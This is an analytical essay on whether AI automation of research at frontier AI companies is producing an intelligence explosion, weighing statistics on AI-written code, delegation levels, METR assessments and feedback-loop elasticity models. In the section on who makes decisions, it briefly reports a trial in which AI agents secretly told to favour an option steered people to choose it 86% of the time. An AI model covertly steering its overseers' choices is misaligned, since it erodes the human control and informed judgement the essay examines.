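The best-known statistic is the share of code that AI writes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), an Apollo Research study of how AI companies delegate research to AI, reports that the share was above 90% by November.

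Anthropic also rates its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work is at or above the level called "AI collaborates", where AI agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the parts. At the next level, AI "leads" and people supervise only in general terms. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic reported no measured category of research in which its AI worked fully autonomously.

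How much AI speeds up the research depends on how much time it saves on the work it shares with people, which the ratings don't measure. If the percentages are shares of working time and the remaining work takes as long as before, AI would make research only 1.35 times as fast by doing its 26% instantly, and ten times as fast by doing the whole 90% instantly.

They can also mislead readers about who makes the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues first present the 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment to AI. But they later acknowledge that people still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model, so the 26% is weak evidence for their first claim. People may still have less influence than their formal control suggests. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option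 that their AI agent had secretly been told to favor.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI both set the intern goal and judged whether it had met it. In the data that Naam used, OpenAI's agents still failed most of the longer tasks without help, so they could do such work, but not reliably.

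By November, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labor. An agent's workday measures how long the agent ran, and many of those days may have produced little. Anthropic, for example, has found that its AI spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for people to respond. OpenAI's ratio therefore doesn't mean that its research workforce had become almost seven times as large.

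That waiting time limits how much AI can speed up research now, but it could make later gains larger. If agents needed half as many responses from people, and the work took the same time, waiting would fall from 80 minutes in every 100 to 40, and each session would finish in 60% of the time. If they never had to wait, each session would take a fifth of the time. Pistillo and colleagues infer that every step towards full automation brings a bigger speed-up than the last, which gives companies a growing incentive to remove people. The arithmetic holds if AI does the remaining work well, but mistakes that people would have caught could waste more time than the waiting did.

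### More code is not the same as more research

Anthropic engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, tried to model what this implies for researchers' productivity. He published the model as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed with it.

Each useful piece of code may need a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing the question and interpreting the result. If this other work used to take half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase would be possible only if the other work had taken no more than an eighth of the time. So if it took more than that, either AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now write more code for each useful result.

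Both possibilities are plausible. A reader of Kwa's post described the second: his team could test product ideas more quickly, but found good ones about as often as before. When code takes less effort to write, it becomes worthwhile to try more ideas, including ones that nobody would have bothered with before. That helps, but much less than an eightfold increase in research would.

Researchers' own estimates are lower than eightfold, though they vary a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff estimated roughly fourfold in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on that model's abilities and risks. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers who used AI in early 2025 were slower with it. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the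 result can't be used to judge their current value, but it is a reason to trust controlled comparisons more than surveys.

Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. Outsiders can't easily check the rest of Anthropic's case because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

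If these criticisms make a staff survey too weak to rule out that AI is dangerously accelerating research, they also make a similar survey too weak to show that AI has made researchers four times as productive.

There is some more direct evidence that AI is improving at parts of research other than coding. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a project with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have also produced better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and that an automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But they add that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.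 These results don't show how much faster AI research as a whole has become.

### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is closer to the evidence we want than any of these statistics, because it starts from the models' progress. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, METR concluded that AI was likely helping Anthropic improve its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

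METR was confident that training compute did not cause the faster improvement, but more staff, more compute for experiments, better data or a new training method could also make models improve faster. METR studied Anthropic's work from the inside, so it could judge these causes much better than anyone with only a graph of benchmark scores. But estimating how much each one contributed still requires judgment, because nobody has measured how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

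The restriction to "well-specified tasks" also matters, because faster progress on these easily checked tasks doesn't imply that the models are improving twice as fast at everything.

Anthropic expects further acceleration. In November, it amended the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, and announced that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This forecast comes from a company whose investors have good reason to welcome it. It also implies that Anthropic did not think it had reached that level yet.

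### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, follows the feedback loop through three links. More research makes algorithms more efficient, so that the same training compute goes further. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models do more research. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the three elasticities multiplied together:

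loop strength = (efficiency from research) × (capability from efficiency) × (research from capability)

If the product is above 1, each turn of the loop produces a larger gain than the last, and progress accelerates without further outside inputs. If it is below 1, the gains shrink toward zero.

Cunningham and colleagues have data for the first two links. They estimate that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, which makes the first elasticity about 1. For the second link, they use the relationship between training compute and the ECI, on the assumption that a doubling of efficiency is worth as much as a doubling of compute. Either would add about 4.5 points, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. (They treat capability as growing exponentially with the ECI. Another scale would change the second and third elasticities but not their product,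 so this test does not require a true scale of intelligence.)

There is almost no direct evidence for the third link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be for the product to pass 1. The third elasticity would have to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

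They then compare this threshold with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

At 9% per point, the strength of the loop (k in the earlier chain reaction) is about 0.56. If a company did 10% more research, its AI would eventually contribute a further 5.6%, then about 3%, and so on, for a total increase of about 23%. The feedback more than doubles the effect of the original increase, but it can't by itself keep progress accelerating.

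This makes the estimate compatible with METR's finding. In the same model, if staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, a loop of strength 0.5 eventually doubles the rate at which capability rises. Anthropic's models could therefore improve twice as fast because of AI even though the loop was well below the threshold. If staff and compute stopped growing, progress would slow. The agreement between the two results does not strongly confirm either, because the economists Cunningham and Parker Whitfill worked on both, and the model leaves out delays.

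The 9% figure could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. That gain also applies only to labor, and research needs compute for experiments too. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labor accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. The loop would then have a strength of only about 0.19 and speed up progress by less than a quarter. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, the loop must be stronger than this.

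The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how quickly algorithms have been improving, and the estimates the paper lists differ widely. The table applies the same formula to each estimate, with the same assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | What it covers | Productivity gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training stage, small models | 42% |
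| 2.5-fold | Main training stage, leading models | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | Main training stage | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration under the highest estimate, but far too small under the lowest. Research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold since companies began running so many AI agents, which raises the threshold above what the highest estimate implies. So the loop could already have passed the threshold, but only if nearly every input has a favorable value.

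The average could also hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled during the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again during the last four, the average gain would still be about 9% per point, but the recent gain would be about 19%, above the paper's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return to extra capability has been increasing. They therefore present their result as an estimate of the situation since early 2025, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

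Even if the loop did pass the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model development than others, and the rest would become bottlenecks. The gains from some improvements are also limited. If a program uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

The loop might also run on a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate even if the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy did not. Success is easier to measure in optimizing code than in much other work, and an AI that became superhuman at optimizing code might remain unreliable at that other work. METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks, which fits this possibility. The result would be an explosion in the ability to do certain kinds of AI research, which might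 or might not lead to a similar rise in general intelligence.

### What leading researchers concluded in September 2026

Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their definition does not include a growth curve, and they describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They argue that automation could break that trend.

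They conclude that the gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point. They base this on other people's estimates and add no measurements of their own.

Most of the paper's evidence is about what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Using published estimates of r, the paper calculates that the pace of progress would then rise tenfold within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The timing also depends on how quickly the process starts. In the simplest model, with r at 1.2, the tenfold rise takes about 20 doublings of efficiency, and these fit into 18 months only if the first doubling takes about two months. With r at 1.9, it takes seven doublings, and the first can take five or six months.

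Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the evidence is weak. They call the evidence on compute mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit AI research. The most important slow process is training, since a single run can take three months or more. They suggest that companies could work around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but they don't know how much that would help.

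The paper is good evidence that people who know the field well, including some inside the companies, are seriously concerned about an explosion. Pachocki acted on that concern in the same month by calling for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. But the participants' concern can't replace a measurement of the loop, and the paper recommends that governments require companies to report the data needed for one, including how much they spend on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers, and what fraction of research contributions comes from AI.

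### The claim that nothing had happened

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that no system had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two rounds, and people had conceived every major advance in how models were built. He concluded that the intelligence explosion remained as speculative as it had been in 1965.

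The claim is still literally true a year later, because none of the reported systems is autonomous over a whole cycle of development. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, but people chose the direction of the research. No company has reported an AI building its own successor without people, or several generations of AI doing so in a row.

El Louadi's evidence against acceleration was weak even at the time. His graph shows the loss of AI models falling smoothly, with no sudden change, but he calculated the losses from the growth of training compute and a scaling law rather than measuring them. The line would have been just as smooth if AI had been contributing heavily to research. He also pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold.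 But scores on that test are capped at 100%, so the gains had to shrink.

He was right that companies were using more and more compute to make progress, and they still are. But he also expected that if AI were helping to improve itself, each further improvement would take less human effort and less compute. That doesn't follow when companies put the effort and compute they save into more ambitious research. AI also doesn't have to work alone to speed up its own development. At Anthropic, it seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress while people still chose the questions and approved the results.
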